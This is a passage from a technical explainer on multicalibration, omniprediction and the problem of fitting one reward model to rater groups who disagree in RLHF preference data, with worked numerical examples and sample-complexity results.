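The distance cannot fall below zero, so the number of patches has a limit. If the smallest group makes up 20% of the comparisons, the tolerance is 0.10, and the audit ignores slices with less than 1% of a group, then each patch lowers the distance by at least 0.002 × 0.10², or 0.00002. A model that starts at 1/2 for everyone has a distance of at most 0.25, so it needs at most 12,500 patches. This is a worst case that assumes exact averages, and the limit is higher when the averages are estimated from data. Repeated audits also affect how many comparisons the developer needs, because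 each patch changes which slices the next audit examines.

We can directly observe the squared error on raters' actual choices, but not the distance from *p*\*. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the standard result that the squared error equals the distance from *p*\* plus a part that no prediction can remove. In the example, the pooled model's error of 0.210 is the sum of a distance of 0.045, which the four patches remove, and an unavoidable 0.165 from disagreement among raters with the same inputs.

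Making a model fairer to groups therefore also tends to make it more accurate here. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can turn any model into a multicalibrated one whose squared distance from *p*\* exceeds the original's by less than 6α, provided the collection also includes the groups of comparisons that received similar predictions from the original model. The bound is loose, since with α at 0.01 it allows an increase of up to 0.06, which is more than the pooled model's whole distance from *p*\* in the example. A more informative companion result shows that if calibration changes the original predictions a lot, it improves them.

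### Finding a group to patch

Each round requires a search for a group with a gap, which is easy with three groups or even fifty. But if the developer records 20 yes-or-no facts about each comparison and wants to cover every group that up to four of them can define, such as older women in Kenya asking about medicine, there are 87,440 groups to search. With ten bands of predictions, a full audit has to check 874,400 slices. Allowing any number of the 20 facts raises the number of groups to about 3.5 billion.

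The alternative to checking every group is to train a second model to predict each comparison's error, *y* − *p*(*x*), within a band of predictions. If a group has a systematic gap, membership in it is correlated with the errors, and a good enough model will pick up part of that correlation. The model's output can then serve as the next patch, even if it doesn't correspond exactly to any group on the list.

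Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that an efficient method of finding such weak correlations (a weak agnostic learner) gives an efficient method of multicalibration, and that the reverse is also true. No efficient method can therefore avoid this learning problem, which computer scientists consider very hard in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are collections of groups for which the running time of every method must grow as some power of the number of groups. In practice, a developer can use an ordinary learning algorithm as the auditor. Any gap it finds on fresh data is real, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

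Okoroafor's paper, from October 2026, adds that checking a finished model can be harder than building one. It assumes a fast search tool that takes a positive or negative weight for each comparison and returns the group with the largest total weight. With this tool, a developer can train a multicalibrated model efficiently. But estimating the multicalibration error of someone else's model, even approximately, can still be NP-hard, which means no efficient method exists under standard assumptions.

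The difficulty comes from the absolute values in the error formula. A group's predictions may be too high at one level and too low at another, and both errors count as positive. The search tool adds up weights with their signs, so the auditor has to guess the direction of the error at every level before each search. With 20 levels, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. A stricter measure called the swap error lets the auditor choose a different group for each level, so the auditor can check the levels one at a time with 40 searches. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a low swap error shows that the ordinary error is also low, but the ordinary error may still be low when the swap error is high.

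These results describe the worst case over all possible collections of groups. A regulator with a list of fifty rater groups can calculate each group's error directly.

### How a calibrated model can be useless

The example of medical and cooking questions showed that a constant prediction can be calibrated overall but useless for ranking answers. Adding groups does not always fix this. Most preference data has no label such as "cautious", so the outcome must be something like "the rater chose the first answer". Suppose the answers are in random order and raters pay no attention to position. Group B then chooses the first answer 30% of the time when it is the cautious one and 70% of the time when it is the direct one, for an average of 50%. The average is also 50% for group A and for any other group defined only by who the raters are. A model that always predicts 1/2 is therefore multicalibrated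 for every rater group, though it cannot rank any pair of answers. The patching algorithm stops immediately if it starts at 1/2.

Multiaccuracy is even weaker. In a Bradley–Terry model, swapping the two answers changes a prediction of *p* to 1 − *p*, so with a random order the average prediction and the average outcome are both 1/2 in every rater group. Every reward model is therefore multiaccurate for these groups, including one with random scores. Multiaccuracy for rater groups is informative only if the outcome has a fixed meaning, as in the running example, or if the groups also depend on the answers.

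Context groups such as "the first answer is longer" let the algorithm detect the problem in group B. Suppose the cautious answer is the longer one. Raters choose the first answer in 70% of comparisons where it is longer and 30% where it is shorter, so the algorithm patches its constant prediction of 1/2 to 0.70 and 0.30, respectively. Among group B's comparisons with a prediction of 0.70, raters chose the first answer only 30% of the time, and the next patch corrects this. The collection didn't need to include "group B and the first answer is longer", because the two orders already had different predictions.

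Groups based on length won't reveal the error if the answers differ in tone but not in length, so the audit must include a group that depends on tone. The same problem arises with groups of raters. In the earlier example of 400 raters, 0.50 was right for each sex and each age group but wrong for older women, so an audit can find the error only if it includes the combination of age and sex.

### One model for many objectives

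Developers may want to use the same predictions for decisions with different stakes. Suppose that, for a question about medication, leaving out a caveat the user wants is nine times as bad as including one they don't want. The developer should then include the caveat whenever the probability that the user wants it is at least 0.10. For a question about films, the two mistakes might be equally bad, and the threshold would be 0.50. If the right prediction for a user is 0.30 in both cases, the developer should include the caveat in the medication answer and leave it out of the film answer.

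A loss function ℓ(*y*, *t*) gives the cost of action *t* when the outcome is *y*. Let *k*_ℓ(*p*) be the action with the lowest expected cost if *p* is the true probability. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, call a model an omnipredictor for a family of losses and a set of benchmark rules *C* if, for every loss in the family,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(y,\,k_\ell(p(x))\big)\big] \;\le\; \min_{c\in C}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,\,c(x))\big] + \varepsilon$$

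The developer trains one model, before choosing a loss, and for each loss it does about as well as the best benchmark rule for that loss. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a model is an omnipredictor for all convex losses, subject to a mild limit on how steeply the loss can change, if it is multicalibrated with respect to the rules in *C*. (The rules take the place of groups, and they can give any number instead of just 0 or 1.)

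The proof considers each predicted value *v* separately. Among comparisons with prediction *v*, multicalibration makes the actions of any rule *c* uncorrelated with the outcome, so variation in those actions does not help in deciding which comparisons to treat differently. When the loss is convex, replacing the actions with their average therefore does not increase the expected loss. The rule then takes a single action for all these comparisons, and the best one is *k*_ℓ(*v*), because *v* is the true frequency of the outcome among them.

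The usefulness of this guarantee depends on which rules the model is compared with. In the example with random order, the model that always predicts 1/2 is an omnipredictor relative to rules that use only the rater's group. But those rules predict whether the rater will choose the first answer no better than a coin toss. A rich collection of rules, which uses features of the prompt and the answers as well as the rater, is a harder benchmark to match.

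The original theorem fails for some non-convex losses. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a stronger version that covers them and needs only calibrated multiaccuracy, which is multiaccuracy plus calibration over the whole population. For a given loss, the multiaccuracy has to hold for functions built from the loss and the benchmark rules. According to *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025), calibrated multiaccuracy recovers many of the benefits of multicalibration and is about as hard to achieve as multiaccuracy alone. However, it does not guarantee calibration inside group B.

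Omniprediction also guarantees only a low average loss over everyone, so a minority can still do badly. Balakrishnan and colleagues study panprediction, which extends the guarantee to every group in a collection. For any loss and any group, the average loss from the model's decisions in that group must be little higher than that of the best benchmark rule for the group. *p*\* always meets this requirement, so the requirements for different groups are again compatible. Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that a weaker condition than multicalibration is enough. Within each group, for every *v*, predictions must be right on average over all comparisons with a prediction of at most *v*. This must also hold when the audit is restricted to cases where a benchmark rule's output is below some threshold. Small errors in opposite directions at neighbouring prediction levels can then cancel, whereas multicalibration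 error adds up their sizes.

These theorems show that fairness to groups implies low loss. In October 2026, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that the reverse fails. In the example of the 400 raters, predicting 0.50 for everyone is multicalibrated for the two sexes and the two age groups, so it is an omnipredictor relative to rules that use sex alone or age alone. Suppose a new model raises the prediction for younger women and older men to 0.70, their true rate, and leaves the others at 0.50. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that moving predictions towards *p*\* never increases the expected loss, so the new model is still an omnipredictor. But it is no longer multicalibrated, because its average prediction is 0.60 for women, men, younger raters and older raters, and the true rate in all four groups is 0.50. Their own example has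 the same structure, but every outcome has probability 0 or 1, and the average prediction is 0.75 against a true rate of 0.50.

Good results on many objectives therefore don't show that a model is right on average for any group, or even for the whole pool. A failed audit shows that some patch would improve the model, but not that another model which passes is better. In the example, the second model fails a check that the first passes, even though it is closer to the truth for half the raters and no further from it for the rest.

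Casacuberta and colleagues also identify a stronger property, loss outcome indistinguishability, that does require fairness to groups. It holds when the model's decisions reduce loss, relative to a benchmark rule, by the same amount whether raters' choices are real or simulated from the model's own probabilities. Under mild conditions, this is equivalent to a form of calibrated multiaccuracy.

The second model for the 400 raters fails this test. In the medication example, suppose an unwanted caveat has a loss of 1 and a missing one has a loss of 9, which gives the threshold of 0.10. The model's predictions of 0.50 and 0.70 are both above it, so everyone gets a caveat. We can compare this with never including one. In the simulation, 60% of people want the caveat, so the average loss per person is 5.4 without caveats and 0.4 with them, a reduction of 5.0. In reality 50% want it, so the losses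 are 4.5 and 0.5, a reduction of 4.0. Giving everyone a caveat is still the best available decision for this loss, but a developer who used the model to estimate the benefit would overstate it by a quarter.

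## Can one score be right for groups that disagree?

The patching algorithm corrected the pooled model only after the developer gave it each rater's group as an input. Most reward models are group-blind, meaning they make the same prediction whichever group the rater belongs to. When groups A and B prefer one answer over another at different rates, a group-blind model cannot match both rates, and a developer can calculate in advance how large the errors must be.

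### The error that averaging leaves

Let *w_A* and *w_B* be the two groups' shares of the comparisons, and *p_A* and *p_B* their chances of choosing the cautious answer. With enough data, pooled training predicts the average, *p* = *w_A p_A* + *w_B p_B*. Because the shares add up to 1, subtracting this from each group's own rate gives

$$p_A - p = w_B\,(p_A - p_B), \qquad p - p_B = w_A\,(p_A - p_B)$$

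Each group's error is the disagreement between the groups multiplied by the other group's share. In the running example, the disagreement is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, so the prediction is off by 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10 for group A and 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40 for group B. With more than two groups, the formula still works if we treat everyone outside a given group as one group and use their average rate.

Collecting more comparisons from the same mix of raters does not shrink these errors. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 reduces the standard error of the pooled rate from about 0.014 to about 0.0014, but the pooled rate is still 0.70 and group B's rate is still 0.30. Hiring another 600 raters from group B would make the groups equal in size and lower the prediction to 0.55. Group B's error would fall from 0.40 to 0.25, but group A's would rise from 0.10 to 0.25.

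A prediction of 0.55 makes the larger of the two groups' errors as small as possible. For any prediction between 0.30 and 0.80, the two errors add up to exactly 0.50, and outside that range they add up to more. At least one group's error must therefore be 0.25 or more, which is half the disagreement.

Whether 0.55 improves on 0.70 depends on the definition of multicalibration error. One definition multiplies each group's error by the group's share, which gives a weighted error of 0.08 for both groups at 0.70. Moving the prediction in either direction raises the weighted error for one group. At 0.55, group A's is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. By this measure, the pooled model is already as multicalibrated as a group-blind model can be on this pair, even though its prediction for group B is off by 0.40.

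A compromise prediction of 0.55 still ranks the cautious answer first, which is wrong for group B, and a prediction below 0.50 would be wrong for group A.

### Errors that cancel

Multicalibration checks averages, which leaves a loophole. A group-blind model can pass the check for both groups if its errors for each group cancel out across different kinds of comparison. Suppose half the comparisons are about health and half are about money, and that the groups swap preferences between the two subjects:

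| | Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Pooled training | Constant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Money questions | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With 800 raters from A and 200 from B, pooled training predicts 0.70 for health and 0.40 for money. Its calibration error is 0.10 for group A and 0.40 for group B. A model that always predicts 0.55 has a calibration error of zero for both groups, since each chooses the cautious answer 55% of the time overall. But it is off by 0.25 for every rater on every question, and its predictions can't be used to tell which questions call for caution.

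When the model knew the rater's group, patching could never make it less accurate. Here, replacing the pooled predictions with 0.55 removes all the calibration error for groups A and B but raises the average squared distance from the true rates from 0.040 to 0.0625. Overall pair accuracy falls from 65% to 55%. Accuracy for group A drops from 75% to 55%, while accuracy for group B rises from 25% to 55% because the pooled model had ranked both kinds of pair against group B's preferences. If the groups were equal in size, a model with ordinary pooled training would predict 0.55 for every pair and pass an audit by rater group.

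Real annotators also tend to agree on averages while disagreeing on particulars. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between the answers of six language models, each labelled twice by crowdworkers and twice by screened experts. The two pools disagreed substantially about individual items but ranked the six models identically. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because each pool gave only two labels per item. The rankings also matched largely because there were so few models. The paper estimates that the same perturbation would change a ranking of ten models with probability 0.86.

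A developer can rule out the uninformative model by adding "group A on health questions" and "group B on health questions" to the list of groups. Predictions on health questions would then have to average 0.80 for A and 0.30 for B. If both groups judge the same health questions, a group-blind model has the same average for both, so it must miss one of these targets by at least 0.25. Meeting the guarantee would therefore require information about the rater.

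Context groups don't have this problem, because the prompt and the answers determine which comparisons belong to them. A group-blind model can be calibrated for health questions as a whole by predicting 0.70, and for money questions as a whole by predicting 0.40, but it cannot be calibrated for each rater group within them.

### How far the published bounds go

Sometimes the input gives the rater away. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, study when ordinary training, with no fairness constraint, produces calibration for groups. They compare a model *f* with the best possible group-aware predictor. If *f* has an average squared error *L*(*f*) and the group-aware optimum has *L*\*, the calibration error for a group with share *w* satisfies

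$$\mathrm{cal}_f(\text{group}) \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\frac{L(f)-L^*}{w}}$$

They split the excess *L*(*f*) − *L*\* into three parts. One comes from having too little data, and another from a class of models too limited to fit the best group-blind prediction. The last is the variance of the group-aware prediction among raters who face the same comparison. For two groups and one pair of answers, it equals

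$$w_A\,w_B\,(p_A-p_B)^2$$

or 0.04 in the running example. More data and larger models can eliminate the other two parts but leave this one untouched. It disappears only when the groups agree or the input reveals who is choosing.

Their main experiment used census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Leaving out the group variable made the predictions only slightly less calibrated by group, presumably because the other personal details were informative enough. A reward model usually has much less information about the annotator. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, which may contain clues about them. But when ten people judge the same set of answers, as in part of Community Alignment, the input contains nothing that distinguishes one person from another.

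This bound limits how large the calibration error can be, so it is most useful when the excess is small, because the error must then be small too. For group B in the running example, it allows an error of up to 0.89, but the actual error is 0.40. A large excess does not prove miscalibration. The constant model for health and money has an excess of 0.0625 but no calibration error for A or B. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt note that a predictor that gives each group its own average rate is always calibrated, and they call such a predictor "pathological". They also prove lower bounds on calibration error, but these concern groups that the input determines, and the bounds shrink as the data grows.

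A lower bound that does not shrink comes from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, who present it as an impossibility result for training with a single reward model. They assume that an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, and that the feature vector never has a length above *D*. Let φ\* be the weights that fit the pooled choices, φ_u the weights that fit group *u* alone, and η_u the group's share. Their Lemma 1 is

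$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}, \qquad \varepsilon = d(u,j) - \max_{k\neq u} d(k,j) > 0$$

Here *d* is the total variation distance between two groups' preferences, and *j* is some other group. For a single pair of answers, *d* is the difference between the two groups' rates. With only two groups, the term after the minus sign is zero and ε is the disagreement, 0.50. The product ε(1 − η_u) is then 0.40 for group B and 0.10 for group A, which equal the errors from the averaging formula. Converting these errors into a distance between weights makes the bound loose. If the only feature is ½ for the cautious answer and −½ for the direct one, the lemma guarantees a distance of at least 0.20 for group B, but the actual distance is 1.69.

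The condition that ε be positive excludes many groups that a pooled model predicts poorly. ε is positive only if group *u* is further from group *j* than every other group is. If group B is split into older and younger halves with identical preferences, ε drops to zero for both halves because they are equally far from A. The lemma then gives no guarantee, although the prediction is still off by 0.40 for every member of B. The lemma also doesn't cover groups in the middle. If groups with rates of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10 make up 80%, 10% and 10% of the pool, the pooled prediction is 0.78. This is 0.28 too high for the middle group, but its ε is negative. The averaging formula covers all these cases.

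Chakraborty and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends the lemma to the trained policy. It compares the policy that is best for group *u* with the policy trained on the pooled reward, and measures how much worse the latter does on group *u*'s own penalised objective:

$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\tau^2 L}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}$$

Here τ is the penalty weight, λ measures how varied the features are, and *L* depends on how small the policy's probabilities can become. The formula is missing a square. The step before it contains the squared distance between the weights, so inserting Lemma 1 should give the square of ε(1 − η_u). Because that product is below 1, the omission makes the bound larger than the proof supports, by a factor of 2.5 for group B and 10 for group A. With the square restored, the argument still gives a positive gap for any group that meets the condition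 on ε.

Chakraborty and colleagues also trained single reward models on preferences that GPT-4 simulated for two groups. One group wanted answers that a primary school pupil could follow, and the other wanted answers that only a specialist could follow.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
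| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the minority's loss in accuracy came at the first step, when the ratio went from 1:1 to 2:1. We would expect this because the ranking of a disputed pair flips as soon as one side has the larger share. The groups must also have agreed on many pairs, since otherwise no ranking could be about 70% accurate for both.

Another of their experiments is weaker evidence that one score can't be right for groups that disagree. They simulated an 80% majority that wanted positive film reviews and a 20% minority that wanted short ones, and the policy trained on the pooled reward wrote positive reviews that were too long for the minority. But the groups had no real conflict. The majority cared little about length and the minority was indifferent to sentiment, so a short, positive review would have suited everyone.

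### Three or more answers

Lemma 1 assumes that a single set of scores can reproduce the pooled rates exactly. That is always possible with two answers, but with three the pooled model can be wrong about the pool itself. Suppose 60% of raters prefer X to Y and Y to Z, while the other 40% prefer Y to Z and Z to X. If each pair comes up equally often, the scores that best fit their choices give these predictions:

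| | Share of raters | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| X over Z | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Y over Z | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The model ranks Y above X, although most raters prefer X. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain this with the Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. Y's Borda count is 70%, X's is 60% and Z's is 20%. They prove that pooled training ranks answers by their Borda counts if it has unlimited data, random pairs and no restriction on the scores.

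Pooled training therefore differs from majority rule, and in this example it favours the minority. It also has the known weaknesses of the Borda count. For example, the 60% could get X ranked first by pretending to like Y least, which would cut Y's average to 40%.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the ranking also depends on which answers the developer gives raters to compare. The Borda count averages over those answers, so the ones that appear more often get more weight. In the example, Y outranks X only if Z makes up more than a fifth of the answers. A developer who generates fewer answers like Z would reverse the order of X and Y without any rater changing their mind.

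Shirali and colleagues examined how often this could matter using 1,519 questions from Pew surveys, estimating scores for each possible answer from different groups' responses. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the ranking for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136 of them. The respondents were answering surveys, not comparing AI outputs, so these figures only suggest that the effect can occur outside invented examples.

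The underlying problem is that a mixture of Bradley–Terry raters usually doesn't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, the log-odds of X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X must add up to zero, because each is a difference between two scores and the scores cancel. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves the converse, that if the log-odds add up to zero around every such cycle, some set of scores fits them exactly. Averaging different raters' probabilities generally breaks this condition, because log-odds are not a linear function of probability.

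Shirali and colleagues give an example in which half the raters assign three answers the scores 1, 2 and 3, and half assign 1, 2 and 4. The product of the three pairwise preference probabilities around the cycle is 0.0478 in one direction and 0.0491 in the other. A single set of scores would make the two products equal. The violation is tiny, since scores that fit the other two pairs exactly would predict that the lowest-scored answer beats the highest with probability 0.081, and the true rate is 0.083. These raters agree on the order, however. When raters disagree on the order, the error can be much larger, as with the 0.18 for X over Y in the earlier example.

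In the worst case, the majority's preferences form a circle, known as a Condorcet cycle. This can happen with only three raters, if their rankings are X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The best-fitting scores are then all equal, so the reward model predicts 0.50 for every pair. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can rank every pair as the majority does unless the majority's preferences contain such a cycle.

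They also prove that at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, if at least three raters each draw a ranking at random from a common distribution, in which some answers can be more popular than others. This doesn't show that cycles matter in practice, because among thousands of possible answers, a cycle may include only ones that no policy would give.

Patching does not help here. If a developer raised the prediction for X over Y from 0.42 to 0.60, corrected the other two pairs and then refitted scores to train a policy, the new scores would predict 0.42 again. This is because the corrected probabilities are the pool's own rates, and pooled training had already found the closest fit to them, in the sense that Pukdee and colleagues describe. A model that predicts each pair directly, without scores, avoids this problem, but if it is group-blind, it still makes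 the same prediction for groups A and B.

### What anonymous choices leave out

Even knowing every choice the pool of raters would make would not reveal how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on US university admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% each gain 10. Mentioning the grant produces an average gain of 1.2, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out. If the poorer students gained only 1 unit each, the average would be a loss of 0.6, but the comparisons would be identical.

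Therefore, no method can always rank answers correctly by average benefit using only anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for raters who always choose the answer that benefits them more, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to raters whose choices are partly random, including Bradley–Terry raters. Pooled training still ranks answers by average benefit if the differences between raters affect every answer independently and in the same way, like ordinary noise. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because family income matters far more for one answer than for the other.

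The hidden difference between raters can also be their instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick an AI system into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, and one trained only on the harmlessness choices did so 3.7% of the time. The model trained on both, with no information about which instructions applied, did so 25.1% of the time. It also predicted the helpfulness choices slightly less accurately than the helpfulness model did (68.2% against 72.6%).

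Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which comparisons came from the same rater helps, even if the rater is anonymous. In the running example, if every rater had a 70% chance of choosing the cautious answer, two independent choices by the same rater would both be cautious 49% of the time. With groups A and B, the figure is 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.09, or 53%. The difference of 0.04 is the variance that Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt identified as the part of the error that more data cannot remove. Asking people the same question twice is impractical, so Shirali and colleagues estimate this variance with a model trained on pairs of different comparisons by the same rater.

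Some apparent disagreement may come from forcing raters to choose. A pooled rate of 70% for the cautious answer would also arise if 40% of raters preferred it and the other 60% had no preference and picked at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that no statistical method can distinguish stable differences between raters from such forced answers using anonymous two-way choices alone. Letting raters decline to choose provides some of the missing information.

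### Predicting a choice and choosing an answer

Telling the model which group the rater belongs to solves the prediction problem for A and B, as we saw with the patched model. In the health and money example, a group-aware model can make four separate predictions, so the requirements for the longer list of groups are no longer impossible to meet.

The AI system still has to choose an answer for each user. If it has information that a user resembles group B, and the developer is willing to let answers vary, it can give that user the direct answer. Often it has no such information, and Shirali and colleagues point out that a developer may want one answer for everyone where truth or safety matters more than taste. In either case, the developer has two accurate predictions and needs a rule for combining them.

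Adding a constant to all of one group's scores for a prompt changes none of the group's predicted choices, so the data cannot determine that constant. A sensible rule for combining the groups' scores should therefore rank answers the same way whatever the constants are. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a weighted sum is the only such rule that combines the scores for each answer separately.

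The rule of choosing the answer whose lowest group score is highest fails this test. If the direct answer's score is set to zero for both groups, the cautious answer scores 1.39 for group A and −0.85 for group B. The cautious answer's lowest score is then −0.85 and the direct answer's is 0, so the rule picks the direct answer. Adding 10 to both of group B's scores raises the cautious answer's lowest score to 1.39 and leaves the direct answer's at 0, so the rule now picks the cautious answer. To use this rule, a developer must first fix a baseline for each group, such as the average score of the reference policy's answers.

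A weighted sum avoids the arbitrary constants but needs weights. Weighting the groups by size puts the cautious answer 0.94 points ahead, and the direct answer would win only if group B had more than 62% of the weight. Shirali and colleagues favour equal weight for each person but consider the choice social and political. They accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

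## How many comparisons does a guarantee for every group need?

In the examples so far, the developer knew exactly how often each group chose each answer. A real developer has to estimate those rates from a limited number of comparisons. Patching makes this harder because the developer uses the same comparisons to find each gap and to correct it.

The simplest task, which serves as a baseline, is estimating how often group B prefers the cautious answer to a single prompt. With *n* independent comparisons, the standard error of the estimate is at most 0.5/√*n*, so 400 comparisons put it within 0.05 of the truth about 95% of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, so an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons.

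### From a square to a cube

Multicalibration requires more comparisons. In April 2026, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* showed that reaching a multicalibration error of ε takes on the order of ε⁻³ comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. That many are enough for any population of raters, and no method can reach that error with fewer for the hardest populations. The result applies when the number of groups grows as fast as any fixed power of 1/ε.

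Calibration for the pool alone takes only about ε⁻² comparisons, since a model can predict the overall average every time. The exponent is the same for a fixed list of groups. Membership in *k* groups divides the comparisons into at most 2ᵏ cells, and the developer can predict the average in each cell, which takes about 2ᵏ/ε² comparisons. This is fewer than ε⁻³ for up to four groups at ε = 0.05, and for up to nine at ε = 0.001. But the model makes only one prediction per cell, so if the groups depend only on who the raters are, it can't rank answers.

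The proof that some lists of groups require the cube uses a staircase with one step for each of *m* equally common kinds of comparison. A step's height is the chance of a cautious choice, which never falls from one step to the next. The odd-numbered steps have known heights. A hidden string of bits determines whether each even-numbered step is level with the one before it or higher by a small amount proportional to 1/*m*.

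A model that predicts the average height for every step is calibrated for the pool, because its overestimates on the lower steps cancel its underestimates on the upper ones. Errors can cancel this way at any predicted value, and since the staircase never falls, they change sign at a single point. The proof uses a list of groups whose combinations closely approximate every such cut-off, so that errors on the two sides can no longer cancel. A model with a low multicalibration error must then be close enough to the true chances to reveal the hidden bits. Telling apart two heights that differ by about 1/*m* takes around *m*² comparisons on that step, so all *m* steps take around *m*³. Since *m* is about 1/ε, apart from a logarithmic factor, the total is about ε⁻³. The list of groups can be short, growing only as the fourth power of log(1/ε).

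The method that achieves this rate comes from online prediction, where comparisons arrive one at a time and the model must predict each choice before seeing it. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) explains the rate using a forecaster who knows the true probability of each choice and rounds it to one of *m* evenly spaced levels. Over *T* comparisons, rounding adds a total error of at most about *T*/*m*. Each level comes up about *T*/*m* times, so chance variation in the raters' choices adds about √(*T*/*m*) per level, or √(*mT*) over all levels. The two totals are equal when *m* = *T*^(1/3), where each is *T*^(2/3). With 8,000 comparisons and 20 levels, each total is 400, or 0.05 per comparison.

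Without groups, a forecaster can do very slightly better than this by adjusting its predictions so that errors cancel. The same paper, from January 2026, proves that groups remove this advantage. Three groups are enough if they can depend on the prediction: predictions well above the true chance, well below it, and close to it. If the groups can depend only on the inputs, the proof needs a number of groups that grows as the cube of log *T*.

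To turn an online method into a finished model, the developer runs the method once through the dataset and saves the prediction rule from every step. The finished model picks one of these rules at random each time it makes a prediction. For *T* comparisons, *m* levels and a list *G* of groups, the conversion adds an error of order √((*m* + log|*G*|)/*T*), which is no larger than the online method's existing error.

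It took eight years to reach this rate. By the same measure, the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs ε⁻⁷ comparisons. Later methods, including one from *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2023), lowered this to ε⁻⁴. The current rate uses an online algorithm from *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023).

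| Rate | Comparisons at ε = 0.05 | Comparisons at ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| ε⁻⁷ (original algorithm, 2018) | 1.3 billion | 10²¹ |
| ε⁻⁴ | 160,000 | 10¹² |
| ε⁻³ (optimal for multicalibration) | 8,000 | 10⁹ |
| ε⁻² (optimal for the pool alone) | 400 | 10⁶ |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful for comparing the rates but not for planning a data collection.

The ε⁻³ rate applies when the model predicts one probability per comparison. Some developers collect more detailed judgments, such as Microsoft AI's 1-to-5 scores, and may want to predict both a group's average score and how much its members' scores vary. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* that calibrating *k* linked quantities like these takes on the order of ε⁻⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾ samples when *k* is 2 or more. Calibrating an average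 and a measure of spread therefore takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ samples, or 160,000 at ε = 0.05.

Predicting only the spread of scores, without the average, would not reduce the data needed, because spread can be impossible to calibrate alone. Suppose everyone gives one answer a score of 1 and another a score of 2. The variance is zero for each answer, but if the model predicts zero for both, an audit that pools them will find a variance of 0.25. If the model also predicts the average, the audit can keep the two answers separate.

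### A model that doesn't toss coins

In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, Noarov and Roth (2026) object to choosing a rule at random for every prediction because two identical people can get different predictions, which makes auditing and reproducing results harder. Until their paper, the best known rate without randomness was about ε⁻⁶, which is 64 million comparisons at ε = 0.05 instead of 8,000.

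One obvious remedy, tossing the coins once and keeping the results, works if every input is rare but can fail if the same input comes up often. Noarov and Roth give an example with two equally common inputs, which could be two pairs of answers. Nobody chooses the first answer in one pair, and everybody chooses it in the other. For the first pair, the model predicts 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise. For the second pair, it does the reverse. A third of the predictions of 1/3 then come from the second pair, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Once the coin tosses are fixed, each pair gets the same prediction every time, and the calibration error is at least 1/6 however the coins fell. Preference data can also repeat inputs, as when ten or more people judge the same set of answers in Community Alignment.

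Noarov and Roth's solution uses some of the data to build a confidence interval for each input's true rate. An input that appears often gets a narrow interval, and the random model may only make predictions in or near it, so fixing the coin toss changes little. A rare input gets a wide interval, but it makes up so little of the data that its error tends to cancel against the errors of other rare inputs. Up to a logarithmic factor, the number of comparisons needed is

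$$n \approx \frac{1/\varepsilon + \log|G|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

This matches the optimal rate, so a developer who wants the same prediction every time pays no more than a logarithmic factor for it.

### A group with 2% of the comparisons

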